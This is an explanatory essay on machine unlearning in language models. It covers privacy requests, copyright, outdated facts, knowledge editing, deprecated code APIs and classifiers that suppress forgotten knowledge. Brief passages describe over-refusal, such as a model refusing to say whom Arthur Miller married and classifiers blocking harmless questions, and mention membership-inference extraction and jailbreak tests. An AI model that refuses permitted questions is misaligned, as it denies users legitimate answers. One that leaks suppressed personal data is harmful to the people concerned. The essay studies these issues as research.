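Bogen and colleagues distinguish three aims pursued in the name of privacy: deleting a person's records from the training data, suppressing outputs that repeat personal information, and suppressing inferences that a model draws from other people's data. Suppose Maria has epilepsy. She described her seizures on a patients' forum under her own name, and a local newspaper mentioned her diagnosis in an article about a charity run. A developer trained a model on both texts and on the records of many other patients.

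Maria may object that nobody asked her before using her forum post. In that case the developer should delete the post and retrain the model, or get as close to that result as it can. The model's outputs about her may not matter for this complaint. Bogen and colleagues note that even inferences about her might be acceptable, as long as they rest on data used with proper consent.

The developer would first have to find her records, but training texts, unlike customer accounts, are not sorted by person. It would also have to decide what counts as hers, since the newspaper article is about the other runners too. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with photographs. A request to delete pictures of one person might cover only portraits, or also family photos and pictures where that person is walking past in the background.

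Alternatively, Maria may be worried that an employer will ask the model about her health. The developer could then train the model not to repeat her diagnosis, or filter its answers. Either measure would also cover copies that a deletion missed, such as the newspaper article. But a filter might need a record that connects Maria with epilepsy, which is the kind of record she wanted removed. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to judge such measures by whether the developer made a reasonable effort, and by how hard testers found it to extract the information anyway.

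This second aim resembles what the EU's top court required of Google in a 2019 ruling on search results. When somebody searched for a person's name, Google had to remove certain links from the versions of its search engine for EU countries, but not worldwide. The court did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. A developer could imitate this with a filter that applies only to users in the EU. Changing the model's parameters would affect users everywhere, unless the developer ran a separate model for Europe.

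A more recent case suggests that hiding information may not always be enough. A man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to erase him from its baptismal register, and the diocese crossed out his details but left them readable. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, an adviser to the court said in October 2026 that the Church must make the identifying details unreadable if the man is entitled to erasure. It could keep the date and place of the baptism if they no longer identified him. The opinion is not binding and concerns a paper register, but the case is somewhat similar to that of a model that refuses to give a diagnosis and then reveals it to a persistent questioner, because the information remains accessible in both.

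The third aim applies even if the training data contains nothing about Maria. Suppose a user tells the model which medicine she takes, and the training data includes 100,000 patients (all numbers here are invented). Of these, 1,000 have epilepsy, and 500 of them take this medicine. Another 495 patients take it for other reasons. A model that had learned these proportions would give Maria a 500 in 995 probability of having epilepsy, or 50.3%. If Maria was one of the 500 and the developer deleted her record, the probability would become 499 in 994, or 50.2%. Even perfectly deleting her record would barely change what the model can infer about her.

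Suppression is therefore the more suitable method, but it is hard to target precisely. A pharmacist may have good reasons to ask what the medicine is usually for, and the answer draws on the same statistics as the answer to the question about Maria. The two questions differ only in that the second names someone. If a company stored the model's guess in a file about Maria, deleting that entry would be easier. Bogen and colleagues note that California's privacy regulators treat inferred information as personal when a business uses it to build a profile of someone.

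The EDPB's test for anonymous models doesn't fully deal with this problem, because it covers only outputs that relate to people whose data the developer used for training. Once the developer has removed Maria's records, she is no longer one of those people. The model could pass the test and still guess accurately that she has epilepsy, and that output could itself be personal data.

### Why the text alone cannot settle it

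Suppose Maria runs a small accountancy firm from home. The company register lists the firm's office as 14 Mill Lane, and she prints the address on her invoices. The same address appears in a private message to a friend, explaining that she moved there to get away from a former partner. A program that looks for addresses would treat the register entry and the message alike. Most people would say that a model may repeat the entry but must not repeat the message.

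Hannah Brown and colleagues argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the context in which somebody shared it. A patient expects a doctor to discuss her diagnosis with a nurse, but not with her employer. Private information also has no fixed form in ordinary language. A program can find telephone numbers because they share a format, but a confession to a friend may contain no name, number or unusual word. Brown and colleagues conclude that removing listed items from training data can't guarantee privacy in any general sense, and that developers should train language models on text that people explicitly produced for public use.

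That proposal would exclude Maria's private message. It would not deal with the newspaper article, which a journalist wrote for the public but which contains somebody else's diagnosis. It also would not help when circumstances change. If Maria closed her firm and withdrew from public life, her entry in the company register would stay the same, but she would have stronger reasons for wanting a model to forget it.

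European law takes some account of context. When authorities weigh a developer's interests against those of the people in its data, the EDPB tells them to consider what those people could reasonably expect. Relevant facts include where the developer got the data, what privacy settings the website offered, whether the people had any relationship with the developer and whether they knew the information was online. The EDPB also suggests leaving out publications that could expose particular people to abuse or physical harm. Almost none of this can be determined from the text alone, so a developer that has kept only the words of a web page, without its source or date, lacks much of the information it would need to judge whether the text is sensitive.

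Consent is even less visible in the text. If a company relies on consent to use Maria's forum post, it may have to erase the post once she withdraws consent, even though the wording hasn't changed.

### What LUME and SemEval-2025 count as sensitive

Benchmarks need a rule that a program can apply, so they usually define sensitive content by its type. LUME, a benchmark by Ramakrishna and colleagues, treats certain details in its invented biographies as sensitive. These details would all be personal data if the people existed, but none belongs to a special category under Article 9 of the GDPR. LUME labels its Wikipedia biographies "public", though they may well mention a real person's religion or politics, which Article 9 does cover.

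The same group organised a competition on LUME's three tasks, "Unlearning sensitive content from Large Language Models", at SemEval-2025, part of an annual series of contests in language processing. The tasks covered invented stories and real documents from the model's training data as well as the invented biographies, so "sensitive" meant little more than "in the forget set". Competitors had to make a model with seven billion parameters unlearn the texts in that set and keep the rest. The organisers received more than 100 submissions from over 30 institutions.

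The final score was the average of three numbers between 0 and 1. The first measured whether the model had lost the forget set and kept the retain set, both when it continued a text and when it answered questions. The third was its accuracy on the MMLU test. The second came from a membership inference test:

$$\text{membership score} = 1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$$

AUC is the probability that the test ranks a random text from the forget set as more familiar to the model than a random text the model was not trained on. If the test does no better than chance, AUC is 0.5 and the score is 1. If the test separates the two kinds of text perfectly, with an AUC of 0 or 1, the score is 0.

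| Team | Forgetting and retaining | Membership score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place (National Technical University of Athens) | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| Second place (Zhejiang University) | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |

The second team did better at making the model forget the right texts and keep the others, but its membership score of 0.048 means that the AUC was either about 0.02 or about 0.98. Since the model no longer reproduced the texts, the likelier explanation is that it now gave them conspicuously low probabilities. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made it famous. Anyone who ran the membership test on Maria's biography would learn that it had been in the training data, but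 not what it said.

The better model for a privacy request depends on the complaint. A person who fears that strangers will ask for her telephone number might prefer the second team's model. Someone whose mere presence in the data is revealing, as it would be in data from an epilepsy clinic, would be safer with the first team's model.

Neither LUME nor the competition tests how well anyone can decide what is private. Their invented people hold no office, have no relatives who share their documents and appear in no newspaper. TOFU, a benchmark built around invented authors, makes the same simplification. The results are easier to interpret because the researchers know exactly which texts contain each detail, but real requests are rarely that simple.

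### When the request is only a name

Maria's simplest request would be "forget Maria Keller", but her name is a poor description of what she wants removed. Other people may share it, so a model that refused every question about a Maria Keller would also refuse questions about a novelist or a swimmer with that name. A text can also identify her without naming her, for instance as the only accountant on Mill Lane. The GDPR covers such indirect identification, but a search for her name would miss it.

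A name is too broad a criterion for sensitivity when the person is well known. A minister may have a good claim to keep her home address out of a model but a very poor one to remove her voting record. Article 17's exception for freedom of expression and information reflects this difference, but an instruction to unlearn everything about the minister would remove both. The model that refused to say whom Arthur Miller had married also failed to distinguish public facts from private ones.

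Many documents also concern several people, who may want different things. If one partner asks a developer to remove information about a divorce from a model, the other may want the settlement to remain known. A court judgment names the parties, the witnesses and the judge. If the developer deleted every document that mentioned one of them and retrained, the model would also lose information about the others. The retrained model would still count as a perfect reference for unlearning.

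Removing one person's data can reduce the privacy of people who stay in the training set. Marino and colleagues call this the "onion effect", because removing one layer of exposed examples can expose the next. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that removing one entity can also damage a model's knowledge of people or things that nobody had named, which may have no obvious connection to the request. A developer who checked only whether the model had forgotten Maria would not notice this damage.

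### Copyright as another claim over data

Copyright creates a similar claim, because a novelist who wants a model to unlearn her book doesn't have to show that the book is dangerous. Marino and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright, including owners' decisions to opt out of text and data mining. Bogen and colleagues explain that US copyright law protects the expression in a work but not its facts and ideas, so a model may summarise a novel's plot in its own words even where it may not reproduce a chapter. Rewording doesn't help with personal data, since "Maria has epilepsy" and "Maria suffers from a seizure disorder" reveal the same thing. Copyright also covers more than exact copies, so deletion is as unreliable here as in the Spiderman example. Bogen and colleagues describe the image generator CommonCanvas,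 which can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse although its developers trained it only on pictures licensed for reuse. A court might have to decide whether a particular drawing infringes, and parody or criticism may be lawful. Listing the novelist's book in a forget set therefore doesn't specify which later uses of it she is entitled to prevent.

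## Is an outdated fact a sensitive input at all?

An outdated fact is a statement that was true when the training text was written but no longer is. *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, an early survey of unlearning by Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023), describes a chatbot that names Boris Johnson as the UK's prime minister because its training data ended before Rishi Sunak took office in October 2022. The survey's correction is now outdated too, because Sunak left office in July 2024.

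There is a reasonable case for counting outdated facts as sensitive inputs. The developer doesn't want the model to give the old answer, and users can't tell that it is out of date because it is worded as confidently as a current one. Some outdated facts are also harmful, such as dosage advice for a medicine that regulators have since withdrawn. Retraining the model to remove an outdated fact is as impractical as retraining it to remove a private address.

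The case against counting outdated facts as sensitive is stronger. Nobody has a right to have Johnson's time in office deleted, and most outdated facts harm no one. Giving no answer would also be wrong, since the user wants the new name. Si and colleagues use the example to explain model editing (their term for knowledge editing), not unlearning. Other researchers mention outdated facts but don't discuss them further. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026) names "outdated or harmful content" in its abstract as a reason for unlearning, but its introduction lists only privacy, copyright, unsafe content and personal information.

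### What a change of prime minister does to a model

A newspaper article from January 2021 that calls Johnson the prime minister is still correct, because it was about January 2021. The model lacks the date Johnson left office and the names of his successors. The example is harder than it looks because Liz Truss held the office for seven weeks between Johnson and Sunak.

Suppose a model's training data ended in early 2022 and somebody uses it that November. The table compares two crude repairs. One deletes every document that calls Johnson prime minister, and the other makes the model say "Sunak" whenever it would have answered a question about the office with "Johnson". The answers in the last two columns are guesses, not experimental results.

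| Question in November 2022 | Correct answer | After deleting the documents | After replacing the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister? | Sunak | Probably Theresa May | Sunak |
| Who was prime minister in January 2021? | Johnson | Probably Theresa May | Sunak |
| Whom did Sunak succeed? | Truss | A guess | A guess |

Deleting the documents could make the model more outdated, since the most recent prime minister left in its data would be Johnson's predecessor. Replacing Johnson's name with the current prime minister's would correct answers about the present but make answers about 2019 to 2022 wrong, including answers to questions that give no date, such as who led the country when it left the European Union. So neither the training text nor the user's question is sensitive in itself, and the same question can have a different correct answer depending on when it is asked.

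The deletion would also be incomplete, because some texts imply the fact without stating it, such as a report that Johnson had moved into 10 Downing Street or a biography of a minister he appointed. There is far more of this latent information about a head of government than about a private person.

Wu and colleagues trained small and medium-sized models on facts about invented people, giving some facts in one wording and others in three. They then tried to remove facts with gradient ascent and with a method that, like SKU, subtracts a change in the parameters. Facts were harder to remove if the model had met them in three wordings, or if they shared a passage with facts to be kept, although putting each fact in its own sentence helped. The models learned these facts in a last round of training, so the results may not carry over exactly to facts learned in the main run. Still, both conditions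 hold for a prime minister's name, which occurs in thousands of wordings, usually in a sentence about something else that the model should remember.

### Does outdated data belong under record deletion?

Triantafillou and colleagues classify removing outdated data points as record deletion, along with removing mislabelled and noisy ones, on the grounds that removing their influence corrects the model's predictions. This works if the remaining data contains the right answer. If 900 documents in a collection call Johnson prime minister and 100 later ones call Sunak prime minister, a model that answers in proportion to its training data would answer "Johnson" 90% of the time. Perfectly deleting the 900 documents would change the answer to "Sunak", but would also remove the model's knowledge of who governed before.

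If training ended before Sunak took office, the 100 documents don't exist. Record deletion would still succeed by its own standard, because the unlearned model would match one retrained without the 900 documents, but both would be wrong about the prime minister. An outdated fact also differs from a wrong label, such as "chair" on a photograph of a cat, because it was once correct and may still be needed to answer questions about the past. Treating outdated facts as concept removal would be worse, because it would remove whatever else the model learned from the collection about Johnson's premiership.

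For knowledge editing, Triantafillou and colleagues suggest a more suitable comparison, which is a model that trained on the correct or desired facts from the start. For a change of office-holder, this could be written as

$$\mathcal{A}(D \cup N)$$

where $D$ is the original training data and $N$ is the set of newer documents about the change. This reference model has read more than the original, whereas the reference models for record deletion and concept removal have read less. By this measure an outdated fact is a gap in the training data, and no forget set can fill a gap.

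### How an edit works

Two methods, ROME and its successor MEMIT, shaped research on knowledge editing from 2022. A language model passes lists of numbers through a series of layers, and each layer multiplies them by large tables of parameters, called matrices. ROME treats one such matrix, $W$, as a store of facts. Its input is a key $k$, a list of numbers that represents the subject, and its output is a value $v$, a list that influences what the model says about the subject.

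To change the prime minister, the developer gives ROME a sentence such as "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" and the new answer, "Rishi Sunak". The program runs the sentence through the model, with various texts in front of it, and records the key that reaches the chosen matrix at the end of the words "United Kingdom". It then searches for a value that would make "Rishi Sunak" the most probable continuation. Finally it changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

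$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

$v - Wk$ is the difference between the value the developer wants and the value the matrix now gives for $k$. $C$ summarises the keys the model normally encounters, and using it reduces how much the edit changes the values for those keys.

Editing one fact can also change facts with similar keys. For example, let $W$ and $C$ both be the two-by-two identity matrix, and let the edit require the key (1, 0) to produce the value (3, 0). The new matrix triples the first number of any input and leaves the second alone. The key (0, 1) is orthogonal to the edited key and still produces (0, 1), but the key (1, 1) now produces (3, 1) instead of (1, 1).

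The opposite problem is that an edit may leave related facts outdated. ROME stores the new answer under "United Kingdom". The procedure does not address what office Rishi Sunak holds, because that question has a different subject and so a different key. MEMIT computes changes for many facts together and spreads them over several layers. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) describes ROME as designed for single edits and MEMIT as its extension to many edits in one pass.

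### Do edits reach implied facts, and do they last?

Editing researchers also use the term "ripple effects", but for how one edit affects neighbouring facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of an athlete who changes teams. Facts that depend on the team should change with the edit, but the athlete's nationality should not. The paper finds that this is difficult because the dependent facts have to change consistently with one another, and because an edit is more likely to corrupt facts that should stay the same if they are close to the edited fact in the model's representations.

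Putting the new fact in context seems to help. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains models on stories that do this. Training on isolated statements instead gave clearly worse results on three datasets, especially on tests of whether a model could apply the new fact elsewhere. In the prime minister example, a short account of how Johnson resigned, Truss replaced him and Sunak followed would include the dates and the missing name, which the statement "the prime minister is Rishi Sunak" leaves out.

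Scores for implied facts can rest on very few edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 100 single edits in models that write by filling in masked words rather than strictly from left to right. On facts that follow logically from an edit, one model scored 0.33 on only nine edits and the other 0.50 on only eight, with or without the paper's proposed improvement.

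How well many successive edits hold up depends on the test. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that about 99% of the edited facts were still in place after 100 successive edits with ROME in another diffusion language model. Generalisation, or how far an edit carries over to related prompts, was weaker. After ten edits it fell to 70% with one way of computing the keys and 80% with a broader one, then recovered to 84% and 89.5% after 100. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested its own method, RoSE, with up to 40 successive edits on two ordinary language models. Llama 3.1's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40, and Qwen2.5's was 64.9% after 40. Edits will score much better on a test that repeats the edited sentence than on one that requires the model to use the fact, and far more than 100 facts change in a year.

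### Looking up the current answer

A developer can have the system search for current documents when a user asks a question and give them to the model with the question, instead of changing the model's parameters. This suits outdated facts well because the old articles stay available for questions about the past, the documents come with dates, and the next change of government requires no new edit to the model.

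Retrieval, which supplies the new facts in the prompt, has weaknesses too. If the search fails, or the system doesn't start one, the model goes back to its old answer. Supplied facts can also disturb answers that needed no update, since it is often unclear in advance whether a question concerns something that has changed. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* compared its training method with supplying facts in the prompt, including a version that gives the model exactly the facts each question needs. The paper treats this version as an upper limit on what retrieval can do, and real searches will do worse.

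### Outdated programming functions

Software provides the most thorough test of unlearning outdated knowledge. Programmers use ready-made functions from collections called libraries, which they call through an application programming interface, or API. When a library's maintainers want programmers to stop using a function, they declare it deprecated and usually recommend a replacement. The old function may go on working for years before they remove it. A model that learned from old code will keep suggesting it. In one earlier test, 37.4% of the API calls written by GPT-3.5, now a very old model, were deprecated.

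Liu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* that unlearning suits this problem better than editing because there are often several good ways to continue a piece of code. In their main example, the model writes five completions for a program that checks whether an object has reached its goal. One uses the deprecated function torch.norm, one uses its replacement, torch.linalg.norm, and three take other approaches, such as comparing the coordinates one by one. An edit that forces the replacement would discard those three. Unlearning should only make the deprecated call less probable.

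They began with 145 pairs of deprecated and replacement functions from eight Python libraries. In public code they found 65,596 programmer-written functions that call one of the replacements, and cut each off just before the call. Three models then completed each fragment five times. A fragment qualified for a model only if at least one of that model's completions contained the deprecated call. This confirmed that the model produced the deprecated call before unlearning, which many unlearning studies never check. The filter left 81 pairs and more than 7,000 fragments for unlearning, and a similar number of other fragments for testing whether the forgetting carried over.

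For the retain set, they took the most frequent non-deprecated call in the same five completions. They also collected similar-looking code that used neither function of a pair, to measure accidental damage. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2, with three billion parameters each, and DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion.

The eight unlearning methods include plain gradient ascent and gradient difference, which adds normal training on the retain set. The KL method keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. The random-label method trains the model to continue the fragments with unrelated text. DPO trains it to prefer "I don't know" to the deprecated call, while NPO and SimNPO only lower the deprecated call's probability. PROD redistributes probability from the most likely token of the deprecated call to the alternatives. The study compares these methods with AdaLoRA-L,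 an editing method that trains selected layers to produce the replacement.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of completions that contained the deprecated call, followed by the percentage that contained its replacement.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder | StarCoder2 | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.5 / 19.6 | 28.3 / 13.6 | 30.2 / 16.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.1 / 3.9 | 11.2 / 12.8 | 4.8 / 18.0 |
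| Gradient difference | 5.4 / 35.3 | 3.8 / 15.0 | 2.0 / 19.6 |
| KL | 4.0 / 13.4 | 13.5 / 14.2 | 9.3 / 23.7 |
| Random labels | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| DPO | 10.7 / 27.6 | 13.1 / 13.8 | 10.3 / 25.6 |
| NPO | 13.1 / 27.4 | 15.1 / 15.9 | 14.1 / 25.8 |
| SimNPO | 1.6 / 0.8 | 6.1 / 6.2 | 3.8 / 14.9 |
| PROD | 12.9 / 14.8 | 9.2 / 13.4 | 4.0 / 4.9 |
| Editing (AdaLoRA-L) | 0.8 / 88.0 | 0.4 / 36.1 | 0.5 / 80.0 |

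Liu and colleagues recommend gradient difference as the best compromise. It suppressed the deprecated call almost as well on new fragments as on those in the forget set. Qwen2.5-Coder's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell only from 51.8% to 51.2%. Training took about eight hours on one graphics card.

Forgetting the deprecated call did not reliably lead the models to use its replacement. With gradient difference, the deprecated call's share of completions fell by 24 to 28 percentage points. The replacement's share rose by 15.7 points on Qwen2.5-Coder but only 1.4 on StarCoder2 and 3.4 on DeepSeek-Coder. If the lost share had gone to the other completions in proportion to how common they already were, and no completion contained both calls, the replacement would have reached about 28%, 18% and 23%, respectively. Only Qwen2.5-Coder exceeded its estimate. Part of its gain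 may come from the retain set, which contained the replacement whenever it was the most common alternative, so in those cases the method also trained the model to use the new call.

Editing did get the models to use the replacement, but it severely damaged their general coding ability, with HumanEval scores falling to 4.3%, 7.3% and zero. Only about 4% of the other functions that a model had originally used in the same place turned up again, compared with 35% after gradient difference. The 35% is hard to interpret because an unchanged model wouldn't repeat all its earlier choices in five new completions either, and the study doesn't report how many it would repeat. The HumanEval drop doesn't have this problem, but it came from applying one editing method to small models with thousands of training examples, so it doesn't prove that every edit is destructive.

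Gradient difference also worked less well on functions deprecated after a model's training data ended, which matters because a chatbot's facts usually become outdated after training. StarCoder2 still produced these functions in 16.0% of completions, against 3.5% for functions deprecated earlier, and used their replacements in 2.3%, against 15.4%. DeepSeek-Coder produced the later group in 12.2% of completions and the earlier group in 1.7%, but the gap in replacements was smaller, at 17.4% against 19.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data presented the later group as valid practice and contained less evidence of their decline. The comparison is rough, because the later group has only three functions for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder, and some libraries were much harder than others.

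Deprecated functions are also unusually well-defined outdated facts, because a library's maintainers announce which functions are outdated, since when, and what should replace them. But a programmer maintaining an old system may still need the old function. The study checked which functions the models called, but not whether the finished programs worked or whether a model could still help with an older version of a library.

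### When being out of date creates a claim

People have a right to object to some outdated information about themselves. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices about the auction of a man's property to recover his social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The EU's top court affirmed the "right to be forgotten" in its 2014 *Google Spain* ruling. It held that even accurate, lawfully published information can become "no longer relevant" as time passes. Google then has to remove the links from results for the person's name, unless the public has a stronger interest in finding them, for example because the person has a role in public life.

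The newspaper could keep the notices on its website, so the man's claim applied only to the connection between his name and an old event. For a language model, the closest equivalent would be to suppress mentions of the auction in answers about who the man is.

The GDPR's accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d), also requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. It requires organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that is inaccurate for the purpose they use it for. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected (rectification). If Maria Keller moves house, a shop that still lists 14 Mill Lane as her current address has to correct it, but its record that it delivered a parcel there last year remains accurate. The law thus makes the same distinction between present and past that is needed to answer a question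 about prime ministers. Rectifying a model could be awkward, though, because an edit that replaced Maria's old address would teach the model her new one, and she would probably prefer erasure.

So far, complaints about chatbots under the accuracy principle have concerned statements that were never true. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. By noyb's account, as reported in The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the date and said that correcting it was not possible. The Austrian authority decided that it was not solely responsible for the case. According to noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Irish regulator passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and it was still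 pending late that year.

In March 2025, noyb (2025) filed a more serious complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. It wanted OpenAI to delete the output and retrain the model to eliminate inaccurate results. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reported that ChatGPT had by then begun searching the internet and no longer made the accusation, but that noyb maintained the false information was still in the system. Retrieval had corrected the answer without changing whatever in the model had produced it. The Irish regulator now leads this case too, and noyb still listed it as pending 20 months after filing.

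No regulator has yet settled what a developer must do about such statements. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million for several GDPR violations, but a court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. Cross-Border Data Forum also noted that no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's first months.

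A lawyer for OpenAI might dispute that the accuracy principle applies. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen asked whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data, and suggested that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. There is little such doubt about an outdated fact like Maria's old address, because it was once true of her and the model learned it from documents about her.

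## Can a sensitive input be recognised from the question alone?

Adding current documents to a prompt can correct an outdated answer without changing the model. Some unlearning methods also leave the model's parameters unchanged and intervene only when someone asks a question. Qiu and colleagues call this inference-time unlearning, where inference means the ordinary use of a trained model. These methods suppress knowledge without removing any of it from the model. For them, a sensitive input is a question that falls under the forget target, meaning whatever the developer wants the system to act as if it had forgotten.

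### How a question classifier works

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a system of this kind, ECO, in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*. A separate, smaller language model, the classifier, estimates the probability that each question falls under the forget target. If the probability is below a threshold, the main model receives the question unchanged. Otherwise, ECO alters the first number in each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the main model. The main model then usually gets the answer wrong.

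Liu and colleagues object to having the system refuse questions that the classifier flags, on the grounds that a model retrained without the data would be very unlikely to give a stock refusal. They therefore adjust the strength of the distortion until the model's test scores match their estimate of a retrained model's scores. On a multiple-choice test, that estimate can be the score for random guessing.

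Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), in *CURaTE*, avoid training a new classifier for every target. Their system turns each forget request into a single embedding that represents the meaning of the whole sentence, and stores it. When a user asks a question $p$, the system finds the stored request $f_i$ that resembles it most:

$$s_{\max} = \max_i \frac{U(p) \cdot U(f_i)}{\|U(p)\|\,\|U(f_i)\|}$$

Here $U$ is the program that computes the embeddings, and a value of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. If $s_{\max}$ reaches a threshold, the system declines to answer. A new request takes effect as soon as its embedding is in the store.

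Suppose the similarity threshold is 0.8 and the store contains "Where does Maria Keller live?" (the scores here are invented). "What is Maria Keller's home address?" might score 0.93, and the system would refuse. "Where did Helen Keller live?" might score 0.70 and get an answer. "Where does the accountant from the charity run live?", which refers to Maria, might score only 0.55, so the model would give out her address. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would prevent that but also block the question about Helen Keller.

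*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a variant that uses the question to determine how to shift the numbers a model computes internally. It reports that the method withstood jailbreaks in tests on models with up to eight billion parameters.

### What the classifier has to learn from

Liu and colleagues train ECO's classifier on examples of questions that fall under the target and questions that don't. If the target is a fixed list of people or a particular book, they train on the whole forget set, because nothing outside it falls under the target. For hazardous knowledge nobody has a complete list, so they train on synthetic examples and use the real forget set only for the final test.

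In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the first version of ECO used a classifier for hazardous knowledge that was trained on the WMDP test questions and relied on a stock phrase. The testing software introduced every question with a line that named its subject. The harmless subjects generally had "college" in their names, unlike the hazardous ones. Without this line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing between two options.

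Thaker and colleagues also trained a simple classifier. When they trained it on the WMDP documents, it did no better than chance at recognising the multiple-choice questions. Training it on a separate set of WMDP questions worked much better for biology. The share of hazardous biology questions that the system answered correctly fell from 63.7% to 31.7%, about as low as with RMU, the method published with WMDP. The score for introductory virology fell only from 52.4% to 49.4%, whereas RMU reduced it to about chance. A classifier can therefore separate specialist from introductory virology better than RMU does, at least when both consist of exam questions from known collections. The cybersecurity score fell only from 44.0% to 39.8%, and the classifier blocked enough harmless questions to lower the overall MMLU score from 58.1% to 54.1%.

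The classifier in *GUARD* (2025) takes the main model's internal representation of the question, averaged over its tokens, as input. Bae and colleagues point out that a developer has to retrain it for every new set of forget requests. They avoid this by training their system on ordinary trivia questions instead of a forget set. Another language model writes a paraphrase of each question and a look-alike that shares many words but means something else. Training moves each question's embedding closer to its paraphrase's and away from its look-alike's. They also test with paraphrased questions, because a system that stores the forget requests would recognise exact copies every time.

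### Harmless wording, alarming wording

A classifier can miss an ordinary question whose answer discloses protected information. In TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, the father of a writer called Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer. When a question named her, ECO's distortion led the model to say that her father was a judge. When the question instead asked about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books", which contains no name and nothing that looks private, the model answered "civil engineer".

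A check that sees only the question can also flag an alarming question that has a harmless answer. For example, "How do I kill a process that has frozen my computer?" is about closing a program. Researchers have built collections of such questions to measure how often chatbots refuse questions they should answer. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) mentions XSTest, which contrasts 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones, and OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts.

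Even rare false alarms add up, because most questions are harmless. Suppose that 100 out of a million questions fall under the forget target, and that a classifier catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would then flag about 5,000 harmless questions, and fewer than 2% of its alarms would be justified. (These figures are invented too.)

### Checking the drafted answer

The words "civil engineer" would have been easy to find in the answer. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues therefore check what the model is about to say. Their system, CURE, first lets the model draft an answer. A search program then looks through a store of excluded content, in the form of questions with their answers, for the entries that have most in common with the user's question and the draft. The model reads the draft again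 next to these entries, this time with a small trained add-on called a corrector, and estimates the probability that the draft leaks something from them:

$$\Pr(\text{leak}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})}}$$

Here $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next token. If "yes" scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88. If the probability is above a threshold, the model rewrites the draft without the excluded information. Otherwise the user gets the draft unchanged.

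Kim and colleagues trained the corrector on school science questions and on TOFU authors they left out of the test. GPT-4o wrote answers that leaked information about these authors, then revised the answers. After this training, excluding something new requires only adding an entry to the store. The search program is reliable, at least on TOFU, where it placed the right entry among its first five results 98.6% of the time.

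The main test used 400 TOFU questions. GPT-4o wrote five indirect versions of each, without the author's name, exact dates or places, and judged whether the answers leaked.

| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Leaks on direct questions | Leaks on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.25% | 15.60% |
| Prompt telling the model that it knows nothing about the target | 58.50% | 22.35% |
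| RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% |
| ECO | 12.75% | 13.85% |
| CURE | 2.25% | 4.80% |
| Model retrained without the forget set | 23.75% | 3.60% |

Kim and colleagues report that CURE cut leaks on indirect questions by 69.2%, from 15.6% to 4.8%. The comparison with retraining is more informative, because the retrained model still leaked 3.6% of the time by guessing. The forget set therefore accounts for about 12 percentage points of the original model's leak rate, of which CURE removed 10.8 and ECO removed 1.75. Gradient difference leaked less than CURE, at 2.05%, but it damaged the model's answers about the other authors, which CURE left intact. CURE took 1.32 times as long to answer as the original model, slightly less than ECO.

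These figures are good evidence for checking answers as well as questions, although the test conditions favoured CURE. GPT-4o wrote the indirect questions, the example answers used for training and the verdicts, and the corrector was trained on authors from the same benchmark.

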